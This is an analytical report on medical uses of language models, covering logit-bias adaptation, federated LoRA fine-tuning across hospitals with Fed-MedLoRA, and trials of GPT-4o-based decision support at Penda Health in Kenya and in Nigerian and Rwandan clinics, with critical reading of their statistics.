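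A simpler method from July 2026 drops the small models. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, learn one fixed correction for each token in the vocabulary and add it at every step. The method improved results in mathematics and reasoning. In medicine, a fixed correction could probably enforce a preferred spelling, but it could not raise a drug's probability for one patient and lower it for another. Learning the corrections also requires token probabilities and many trial answers. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) notes that the paid queries needed to train such add-ons can become expensive, a particular problem for institutions that turned to them to save money.

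## Training across hospitals without pooling records: Fed-MedLoRA

A small hospital often has too few records to fine-tune a model well, and privacy law makes it hard to pool them with another hospital's. Federated learning lets several hospitals train one model together while each keeps its records on its own computers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Federated and Parameter-Efficient Framework for Large Language Model Training in Medicine*, used it to fine-tune language models with 8 billion parameters. In simulations, their method, Fed-MedLoRA, came within about two points of pooled training with two sites, but fell further behind on some tests with three.

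### One round of training

Federated learning repeats four steps:

1. A central server sends every hospital the same model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records for a short time.
3. Each hospital sends back its changed weights, but no records.
4. The server averages the changes, counting hospitals with more records more heavily, and starts the next round with the result.

Suppose training raises one weight by 0.3 at a hospital with 100 notes and by 0.1 at a hospital with 300. The server raises it by

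$$\frac{100\times 0.3+300\times 0.1}{400}=0.15$$

In Fed-MedLoRA, every site stores the same frozen model and sends only the small LoRA matrices. For Llama 3.1 8B, that means 41.9 million numbers instead of 8.03 billion, a reduction of 99.5%. (The paper's abstract gives 98.5%, which doesn't match these counts.) At 32 bits per number, this reduces each transfer from 32 gigabytes to 168 megabytes. A hospital that can upload 20 megabits per second would finish in about a minute instead of three and a half hours.

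The experiments used only two rounds, so even the full model could have been sent overnight. For a small hospital, LoRA's memory savings matter more than its savings in data transfer.

### Why averaging the matrices separately is inexact

LoRA changes a layer by the product of two matrices, $BA$. The server should therefore average the products from the different hospitals. Fed-MedLoRA instead averages the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately, then multiplies the two averages. Single numbers are enough to show the difference. If one site has $B=1$ and $A=1$, and another has $B=3$ and $A=3$, then

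$$\frac{1\times1+3\times3}{2}=5,\qquad \frac{1+3}{2}\times\frac{1+3}{2}=4$$

Averaging the two matrices separately can give the wrong result even when the hospitals agree on the change. One site might reach a change of 4 with $B=1$ and $A=4$, and another with $B=4$ and $A=1$. The separate averages are both 2.5, and their product is 6.25 instead of 4. *FLAME* (2026) describes this problem, in which different pairs of matrices represent the same change. The sites start each round from identical matrices, which limits the error, but *CFLoRA* (2026) warns that the error may grow with longer local training and that it compounds over the rounds.

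Averaging the products has a drawback of its own. With ten hospitals and matrices of rank 16, the average can have a rank of up to 160, too high to fit back into rank-16 matrices for the next round. *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) keeps the separate averages and adds the leftover error to the frozen weights, which in the first example means adding 1 to the 4. *FLoRA* (2024) stacks the sites' matrices side by side, which is also exact:

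$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}=5$$

Fed-MedLoRA's aggregation formula includes no such correction. As printed, it also divides by the number of sites, although the weights already add up to 1. With two sites, that would halve both matrices, so their product would be a quarter of the intended change. The extra division is probably a misprint, but a hospital that wants to use the method should start from the released code rather than the formula.

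### Giving some hospitals more weight

A second version, Fed-MedLoRA+, is for hospitals whose notes differ in quality or content. The server keeps a few labelled notes (five in the experiments) and tests each hospital's model on them. If hospital $k$ has $n_k$ training examples and its model's error on the test notes is $\ell_k$, its share of the average is

$$C_k=\frac{n_k e^{-\ell_k}}{\sum_i n_i e^{-\ell_i}}$$

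If one hospital has 100 examples and an error of 0.5, and another has 300 examples and an error of 1.0, the second would get 75% of the weight based on the number of examples alone. Its higher error reduces this to 65%.

This protects the shared model from a hospital with careless labels. But a rural hospital with good labels, which already has less influence because it is small, could lose more if its patients differ from those in the five notes. The partners therefore need to agree on whose notes the server keeps. Fed-MedLoRA+ still averages $B$ and $A$ separately.

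### Extracting facts from notes

The group tested the method on extracting information from notes. The model has to mark every medical problem, treatment, test and drug in a note ("entities") and link each one to its details ("relations"). In the invented sentence "No chest pain, continue metoprolol 25 mg twice daily", it should mark "chest pain" as a problem and "metoprolol" as a drug, then link "no" to the pain, and the strength and frequency to the drug. Neither task involves clinical reasoning, such as judging whether metoprolol suits the patient.

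A hospital could use such a model to find patients for a trial or to watch for side effects. High scores are no evidence that the model would make fewer of the errors that Rao and colleagues or NOHARM measured.

The five collections of notes contain only 365 documents, with 42,198 labelled entities and 41,570 relations. Three collections supplied both training and test notes: MIMIC-III, from intensive care in Boston; MTSamples, a public set of sample medical reports; and notes from UT Physicians in Texas. The other two, I2B2 and a small set from Yale New Haven Health, served only for testing. The researchers simulated a network of hospitals by treating each training collection as a separate hospital.

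### Results with two and three sites

The table shows the main results with two sites. They are strict F1 scores, which require the model to mark exactly the right words.

| Method | Entities, MIMIC-III | Entities, MTSamples | Relations, MIMIC-III | Relations, MTSamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 55.6% | 60.2% | 12.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 34.5% | 43.7% | 20.3% | 5.6% |
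| Bio_ClinicalBERT, one site | 75.3% | 79.2% | 43.4% | 47.4% |
| Llama, one site | 80.3% | 84.3% | 64.8% | 72.1% |
| Llama, Fed-MedLoRA | 84.7% | 85.8% | 85.0% | 81.7% |
| Llama, Fed-MedLoRA+ | 85.0% | 86.6% | 86.0% | 82.6% |
| Llama, pooled notes | 85.6% | 87.0% | 86.7% | 83.1% |

The scores for training on one site's notes are averages over models trained at different sites, so their seemingly large shortfall on relations is misleading for a hospital that has its own labels. For example, the 64.8% for MIMIC-III includes a model trained only on MTSamples. A model trained and tested on MIMIC-III alone probably did better, but the main tables don't give its score.

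Tests on notes from outside the training sites avoid this problem, because none of the models trained on them. On the Texas and I2B2 notes, Fed-MedLoRA+ beat the one-site average by 3 to 6 points on entities and by 6 to 7 on relations. This is the paper's best evidence that training together helps. However, I2B2 partly overlaps with the training sites, since some of its notes come from Beth Israel Deaconess, which also supplied MIMIC-III.

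The strict scores may also understate GPT-4o's ability. When a partial overlap counted as correct, its entity score on MIMIC-III rose from 55.6% to 81.5%, compared with 94.9% for Fed-MedLoRA+. Much of the gap under strict scoring therefore reflects the labellers' habits in marking where a phrase begins and ends. GPT-4o still scored only 28.9% on relations. A newer model with a few solved examples in the prompt might do much better.

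Adding the Texas notes as a third site lowered the scores on MIMIC-III:

| MIMIC-III test notes | Two sites | Three sites |
|---|---|---|
| Entities, Fed-MedLoRA+ | 85.0% | 80.3% |
| Entities, pooled notes | 85.6% | 84.0% |
| Relations, Fed-MedLoRA+ | 86.0% | 77.1% |
| Relations, pooled notes | 86.7% | 85.1% |

Li and colleagues suggest that the third site made the data more varied. That would explain the fall of 1.6 points on each task with pooled training, but federated training lost more on the same notes. Most of the federated loss must therefore come from training the sites separately and combining their work on the server, and averaging $B$ and $A$ separately may contribute. Some of the loss could also be chance, because the three-site scores have margins of error of two to six points. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, warns that federated learning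 can introduce unexpected imbalances in accuracy. A hospital should test the shared model on its own notes each time a partner joins.

The group also tested a model with 1 billion parameters by splitting the training notes at random into as many as ten parts and treating each part as a hospital. The drop in performance compared with pooled training was about 2% according to the abstract, but 3.9 points on entities and 7.5 on relations with ten sites according to the results section. The drop could be larger across real hospitals, because their notes may differ systematically and random parts don't.

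Hospitals that have labelled only entities can still take part, but relation scores fall. In the two-site experiment, removing the relation labels from MTSamples lowered relation scores by 3 to 6 points. In the three-site experiment, removing them from the Texas notes lowered the relation score on those notes from 91.3% to 77.2%, about the same as the one-site average.

### A new hospital with few labels

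The group labelled 488 entities in four Yale patients' records and used them only for testing, so the models had no training on Yale's notes. Fed-MedLoRA+ trained on three sites scored 73.0%, compared with 39.7% for the original Llama and 73.3% for pooled training. Fed-MedLoRA+ scored 85.4% when partial overlaps counted as correct.

A hospital that contributes nothing could therefore gain a lot from a model that others have trained. But the Yale comparison doesn't include a Llama model fine-tuned at one site, so it can't show how much of the 33-point gain came from training across several hospitals. Ordinary fine-tuning on a single public collection might have achieved most of it. Four patients are also too few to show which kinds of note are hardest for the model, and the group didn't label relations at Yale.

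The group examined 200 errors from the other four collections. In 90, the model had found the right phrase but marked too many or too few words, which is often harmless. In 72, it had missed an entity altogether, so a hospital that relies on the model to find every drug reaction would need another check.

### What noise protects

Even when notes stay inside the hospital, shared training updates can expose large parts of the training data, according to *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*. One variant of Fed-MedLoRA therefore limits the size of each matrix to a fixed value $C$ and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$ to every number before it leaves the hospital. The noise should make it harder for a curious server operator to reconstruct the notes from the matrices.

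Strict entity scores fell by at most 0.4 points with noise of $\sigma=0.001$, by at most 1.1 points with $\sigma=0.005$, and by 4.5 to 6.2 points with $\sigma=0.01$. The group didn't report how the noise affected relation scores in these tests.

The researchers do not claim a formal guarantee of differential privacy, and they leave tests of the noise against real attacks to future work. A guarantee based on these settings would offer almost no protection. Two matrices of the maximum size can differ by $2C$, which is 200 times the standard deviation of the noise even at $\sigma=0.01$. Someone with two candidate matrices this far apart could nearly always tell which one the hospital had sent. The noise might still stop cruder attacks.

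Encryption can let the server average the updates without being able to read them. *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (Bottomly, Barnes and colleagues) cites tests in which one such method lengthened training by 20% and made messages 15 times larger. At that ratio, Fed-MedLoRA's transfers would grow to 2.5 gigabytes and take 17 minutes on the connection described above. But every partner still receives the finished model, and encryption does not protect notes that the model has memorised.

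### Federated models in hospitals

Hospitals do not yet seem to use federated language models routinely. The closest large project is the Cancer AI Alliance, in which four leading US cancer centres spent a year building a shared platform. Fred Hutch (2026), one of the four, describes two of the eight pilot projects. In one, the centres will train a model on their own patients' data to predict who needs early radiation for cancer that has spread to the bones. The other uses data on about 30,000 lung cancer patients to test a language-model tool that plans an analysis, writes and runs the code, and interprets the results. Neither project, as described, trains a language model across the centres.

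The pilots use data from more than a million patients, according to *Cancer AI Alliance debuts cancer research platform* in Becker's Hospital Review. Dana-Farber, another member, lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the companies that provide funding and technical help. A group of rural hospitals would have trouble finding such support.

### What a small hospital would need

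The hardware is affordable. These are the requirements for the two model sizes in the two-site experiment:

| | 8 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for training | 14.0 GB | 2.2 GB |
| Memory for use | 6.8 GB | 1.2 GB |
| Total processor time | 6.9 hours | 1.8 hours |

The larger model fits on a 16-gigabyte graphics card, and the smaller one runs on a good laptop. With Fed-MedLoRA+, the smaller model scored one to four points lower than the larger one. For a hospital that only wants to extract facts, that is a reasonable trade-off for much cheaper equipment.

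Labelling the training documents would cost more than renting a processor. The 25 MIMIC-III training documents have 12,542 labelled entities and relations. At ten seconds per label and $150 an hour, labelling them would cost about $5,200, while renting a processor for 6.9 hours at $3.39 an hour would cost $23.

Reaching an agreement among the partners could be the hardest part. Bottomly and colleagues, who work at Oregon Health & Science University and NVIDIA, rate both the data and the model as high risk when a language model is trained on identifiable records. They would require checks for bias, memorisation and resistance to attack, along with encryption, differential privacy or both. The partners also have to decide whether the lead hospital may run its own code on the others' computers. If they refuse, their own staff must install every update. A hospital with two IT staff could hardly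 do this work alone, though a university partner might do most of it.

If the partners can lawfully pool de-identified notes, they should consider doing so, since pooled training is simpler and scored higher in nearly every strict comparison. If they can't, a small hospital may do best to let larger ones train the model and ask for a copy. The small hospital would still need the right to use the model and enough labelled notes of its own to test it.

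## Rented models in clinics with few resources: trials in Kenya and Nigeria

Clinics that can't train a language model can rent one. Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, to check clinicians' notes during each visit. Clinicians with the tool wrote better diagnoses and treatment plans, but a randomised trial of nearly 10,000 patients found no clear fall in treatment failures. One reason, suggested by a study in Nigeria, is that revised plans can look much better to a doctor reading the notes than to one who has examined the patient.

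### How AI Consult checks a visit

Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, deliver most primary care in Kenya. At Penda, they type their notes into an online record. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's tool, AI Consult, which sends the notes so far to GPT-4o whenever an officer leaves one of the main fields (complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines). The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

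Green shows a tick. Yellow shows a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a box that the officer has to acknowledge before going on, but the officer can still reject the advice. In one case, an officer prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a 17-month-old with watery diarrhoea, although a stool test had found no parasites. A red box opened with advice that the child didn't need the drug, and the officer removed it from the prescription.

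The prompt supplies the local knowledge through a summary of clinical guidelines, facts about Penda's clinics, and examples of red, yellow and green responses for each part of the visit. Penda adjusted the alerts by editing this text. It added examples so that missing vital signs would trigger a red alert, and relaxed the standard for patient histories after officers got too many warnings. Because this knowledge is in the prompt, Penda can also switch to another model without training anything.

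An earlier version required officers to press a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 records from the summer of 2024, when Penda was using that version. The advice agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time, yet the physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these reached the final notes. In 118 visits, a risk in the officer's first notes was gone from the final notes.

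Penda's own audit of the early version had found nothing unsafe in 99 pieces of advice. If 7.8% of the advice were harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 pieces would be about one in 3,000. The two sets of reviewers probably had different standards for harm.

### The 2025 study: fewer errors in the notes

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the automatic version to a randomly chosen half of the officers in 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues, who work at Penda and OpenAI, compared nearly 40,000 visits in a study that OpenAI paid for. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. These results are from March onwards, after officers had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

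| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

Even with the tool, about half the treatment plans contained an error that the physicians thought mattered clinically.

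The tool also did little until Penda pressed officers to use it. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be chance. The software checked the other group's notes too but hid the alerts, so Penda could compare the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert. At first, this was 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda then appointed champions in each clinic, coached officers individually and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

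The physicians judged only what officers had written. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, which can make care look better. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29). When Penda phoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of those in the tool group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda had no such data for about 60% of the patients.

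### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patient outcomes more thoroughly in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026). Their trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, ran in all 16 clinics from April to July 2025. They randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 of them to use AI Consult. They assigned officers rather than patients because an officer who learned something from the tool would still know it when treating the next patient.

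The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Staff phoned after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group a patient was in. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians made the final decision on each reported event.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after the group adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The true effect could be anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

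The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Clinic with milder illness | Clinic with more serious illness | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
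| Failures without the tool | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |
| Failures with the tool | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The tool lowers the failure rate by a fifth at each clinic but seems to raise it overall, because most of the patients in the tool group were at the clinic with sicker people. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate. Adjusted estimates favoured the tool at 14 of Penda's 16 clinics, but these 14 results are not independent, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

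### Notes, prescriptions and safety

The physicians also graded 2,000 sets of notes. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). Care may have improved less than the ratings did, because officers could copy the model's suggestions straight into their notes.

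Prescribing changed little with the tool. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 76% got antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Of the patients given malaria drugs, 6 of 30 with the tool had a negative malaria test or no test, compared with 7 of 29 without it. With such small groups, the trial could have missed a large improvement. Across all patients, antibiotic spending was 15 cents per patient lower with the tool, and the model cost 4 cents per patient. The researchers did not plan that comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence.

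The panel rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe to some degree. Officers fully followed only 20% of the alerts and partly followed another 57%. US physicians in the NOHARM trial also left out much of the good advice a model gave them.

Six patients died during the trial and 27 were admitted to hospital. Reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool, and the article's abstract describes it as safe. But finding no such harm in 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,600, which would be 250 patients a year at Penda's 400,000 annual visits. According to the article, the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

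### What the trial could have detected

The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$, each group needs about

$$n = 1.5\times 7.84\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients. The 7.84 comes from the usual standards for significance and power, and the 1.5 is the trial's allowance for the similarity of patients who see the same officer. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, close to the trial's adjusted estimate, $n$ is about 16,000, or 32,000 patients in all. The trial had less than a third of that. With its actual size, it could reliably detect only a fall to about 1.1%.

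In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, gives a much higher figure of 139,000 patients. He may be referring to hospital admissions and deaths, which are rarer still. The article says detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

An improvement in care might also have little effect within 14 days. About 60% of the patients had a fever or infection, and most such illnesses pass whatever the clinician does. An unnecessary antibiotic counts as an error in the notes, but the patient usually gets better anyway. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes, but the benefit takes years to appear. Michigan Public describes a four-month-old boy with a stuffy nose whose fast heart rate triggered a yellow alert. The officer listened to his heart, heard a murmur and sent him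 to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert he would have gone home, and he might well have had no trouble in the next two weeks.

Patients' behaviour can make bad prescribing look good. In the 2025 study, patients who got inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care outside Penda afterwards (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the medicines.

The comparison may also have understated the tool's effect. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could share what they learned. Penda's earlier study ended four days before the trial began, so if the trial reassigned officers, some in the control group had already spent weeks learning from the tool. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, which leaves less to improve. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with fewer resources might benefit more. The Nigerian study, which tested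 a model with less qualified staff, gives little support for that.

### Nigeria: two clinicians for every patient

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, worked in two private clinics in the city of Kano. The 21 health workers had three-year diplomas that focus on prevention and basic care. In many public clinics, such workers are the only staff a patient sees. Each of the 660 visits went through four steps:

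1. A health worker talked to the patient and wrote a plan.
2. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker revised it.
3. A physician saw the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment.
4. The physician later rated the worker's two plans without being told which was which.

Nobody received treatment based on the worker's plan, so the study could compare both versions of the plan for the same patient without risk. The physicians' ratings cover only 450 patients, mainly because the software at first always showed the physicians the original plan before the revised one. The working paper does not name the model that gave the feedback, so it is hard to compare that model with GPT-4o at Penda.

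Workers took the feedback seriously. They changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnoses for 41% and the tests for 33%, and after 95% of visits they said the model had helped them provide better care. The physicians saw much less improvement:

| Problem in the plan | Before feedback | Change after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Any error in treatment | 64.2% | −0.9 points, could be chance |
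| Missing diagnosis | 42.6% | None |
| Missing medicine | 38.3% | −2.5 points |
| Missing care instructions | 41.1% | −2.2 points |
| Wrong or unnecessary medicine | 20.8% | +0.4 points, could be chance |

The number of tests that physicians considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. Plans with the most serious expected harm became slightly less common, but the change was not significant at the 5% level. For treatment errors of any kind, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of 2. This excludes a fall as large as the 7 points found at Penda, although the two studies defined errors differently.

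### What chart review would have concluded

Three academic doctors from Kano also read the notes for 59 of the patients, with two doctors rating each one. Abaluck and colleagues chose patients whose original plans the physicians had rated as very harmful, or whose ratings had changed a lot. Here are both groups' ratings of the same plans:

| | Academic doctors, from the notes | Physicians who saw the patients |
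|---|---|---|
| Any error, before feedback | 63% | 93% |
| Change after feedback | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Risk of long-term harm, before feedback | 20% | 47% |
| Change after feedback | −8.4 points | −6.5 points |

The physicians who had examined the patients found no statistically significant improvement, although the model appeared to prevent a quarter of the errors when judged from the notes alone. The 2025 study at Penda relied on chart review, so its results may also be too favourable.

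The contrast is uncertain, however, because with 59 patients, the 12-point difference between the two groups' results for any error falls just short of statistical significance if the errors in the two estimates are independent. The two groups also nearly agree about the size of the improvement on long-term harm.

Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with high blood pressure. The model led workers to do more about it, and the academic doctors valued this more than the physicians did. The physicians may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep taking the pills, or may have thought mainly about that day's complaint. Seeing the patient helps a doctor judge a fever, but it doesn't necessarily help in judging the risk of a stroke in ten years.

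The clinic's own prompt was closer to the physicians' view, instructing the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition. But putting a local rule in the prompt does not guarantee that the model follows it. The paper's sample feedback, for a woman with a painful joint and a reading of 163/107, begins with advice to the worker to recheck and manage her blood pressure.

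### Laboratory tests

Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to eligible patients with relevant symptoms, including patients whom the physician had not tested. The results of these tests do not depend on anyone's opinion of a plan. The table shows how many cases the tests requested by the workers would have found. It counts patients without relevant symptoms as free of the condition unless a physician's test showed otherwise.

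| Condition | Patients who had it | Cases found, before and after feedback | Tests on patients without it, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 of 575 | 13, 12 | 300, 278 |
| Urinary infection | 15 of 354 | 2, 3 | 25, 38 |
| Anaemia | 49 of 449 | 4, 5 | 37, 60 |

Across the three conditions, the feedback raised the number of cases found from 19 to 20 out of 79. Needless malaria tests fell by 22, in line with the prompt's instructions, but needless tests for anaemia and urinary infection rose by 36. The single malaria case was lost because the worker misunderstood the model's advice to make sure the test was positive before treating, and removed the test but kept the drug. The feedback made no significant difference to whether patients with these conditions would have got the right treatment. The study took place in the dry season, so it gives little evidence about months when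 malaria is common.

The physicians' own tests found only 16 of the 79 cases, though with far fewer needless tests. A plan can therefore differ from the physician's and still be right. This matters when interpreting another part of the study, in which GPT-5 compared each piece of feedback with the physician's plan. The feedback contained an average of 3.8 suggested changes per patient, of which about 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Workers followed a third of the suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that agreed with the physician.

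Incomplete notes explain part of the problem, because a worker who does not ask about a symptom can't tell the model about it. When the researchers replaced the worker's description with the physician's, the advice on tests improved, but the model still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's. A better model might do more with the same notes, but it would still depend on what the worker asked and wrote down.

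### Local languages and local medicine

Both tools worked on notes in English. In Rwanda, 101 community health workers recorded questions about typical patients in Kinyarwanda, the national language. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from five models with those of local doctors and nurses. Expert raters scored the answers to 506 questions on 11 measures, including understanding of the local context.

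The best models, Gemini 2 Flash and GPT-4o, averaged about 4.5 out of 5, and Gemini scored 0.83 points higher than the local doctors. Scores in Kinyarwanda were only 0.15 points lower than in English. But Meditron-70B, the only medical model tested, scored lowest of the five in English and gave unusable answers in Kinyarwanda, so a clinic that picks a medical model might not be able to use it in the language its staff speak.

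Answers in Kinyarwanda used 30% more tokens, but they still cost less than half a cent each. The clinicians' answers cost about $4 to $5, which the group considers an overestimate because it paid consulting rates.

This test has the same weakness as chart review, because the experts graded written answers and seemed to prefer the models' long, structured replies to the clinicians' short ones. Nurses had removed about a fifth of the questions for poor quality and linguists had corrected the transcripts, so a health worker speaking into a phone in a noisy village would give the model worse input.

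At Penda, officers asked for closer attention to Kenyan guidelines on meningitis, heart attacks and pregnancy, and to the drugs that clinics stock. Korom and colleagues think that good prompts can provide this without fine-tuning. That seems right for rules that fit on a page, but somebody has to write the page, test it and update it when the guidelines change.

### What a clinic needs besides the model

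At 4 cents per patient, GPT-4o would cost Penda about $16,000 a year for all its visits. Penda could use it so cheaply because it already had electronic records, introduced in 2017, and its own quality and IT teams. A clinic with paper notes has nothing for such a tool to read, and one with an unreliable connection would lose the advice during an outage. Even Penda's system became too slow when many officers used it at once, and engineers had to rebuild part of it.

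Staff also have to change how they work. Some of Penda's officers used to write their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so the tool's advice came too late. Penda taught them to type during the visit. In the 2025 study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At those speeds, an officer would see 18 patients in five hours instead of 23. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay may shrink with practice, but a clinic with a long queue should measure it.

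Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, which leaves most of the work of watching for bad advice to the clinics. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi who was not involved in the trial, told Michigan Public that even approved AI can cause harm and needs continuing oversight.

Other organisations can rent a test copy of Penda's record system and AI Consult for $700 plus up to $500 a month, but they would have to negotiate a separate contract to use the software with patients. At Penda's rate, the model alone would cost a clinic with 20 visits a day about $290 a year.
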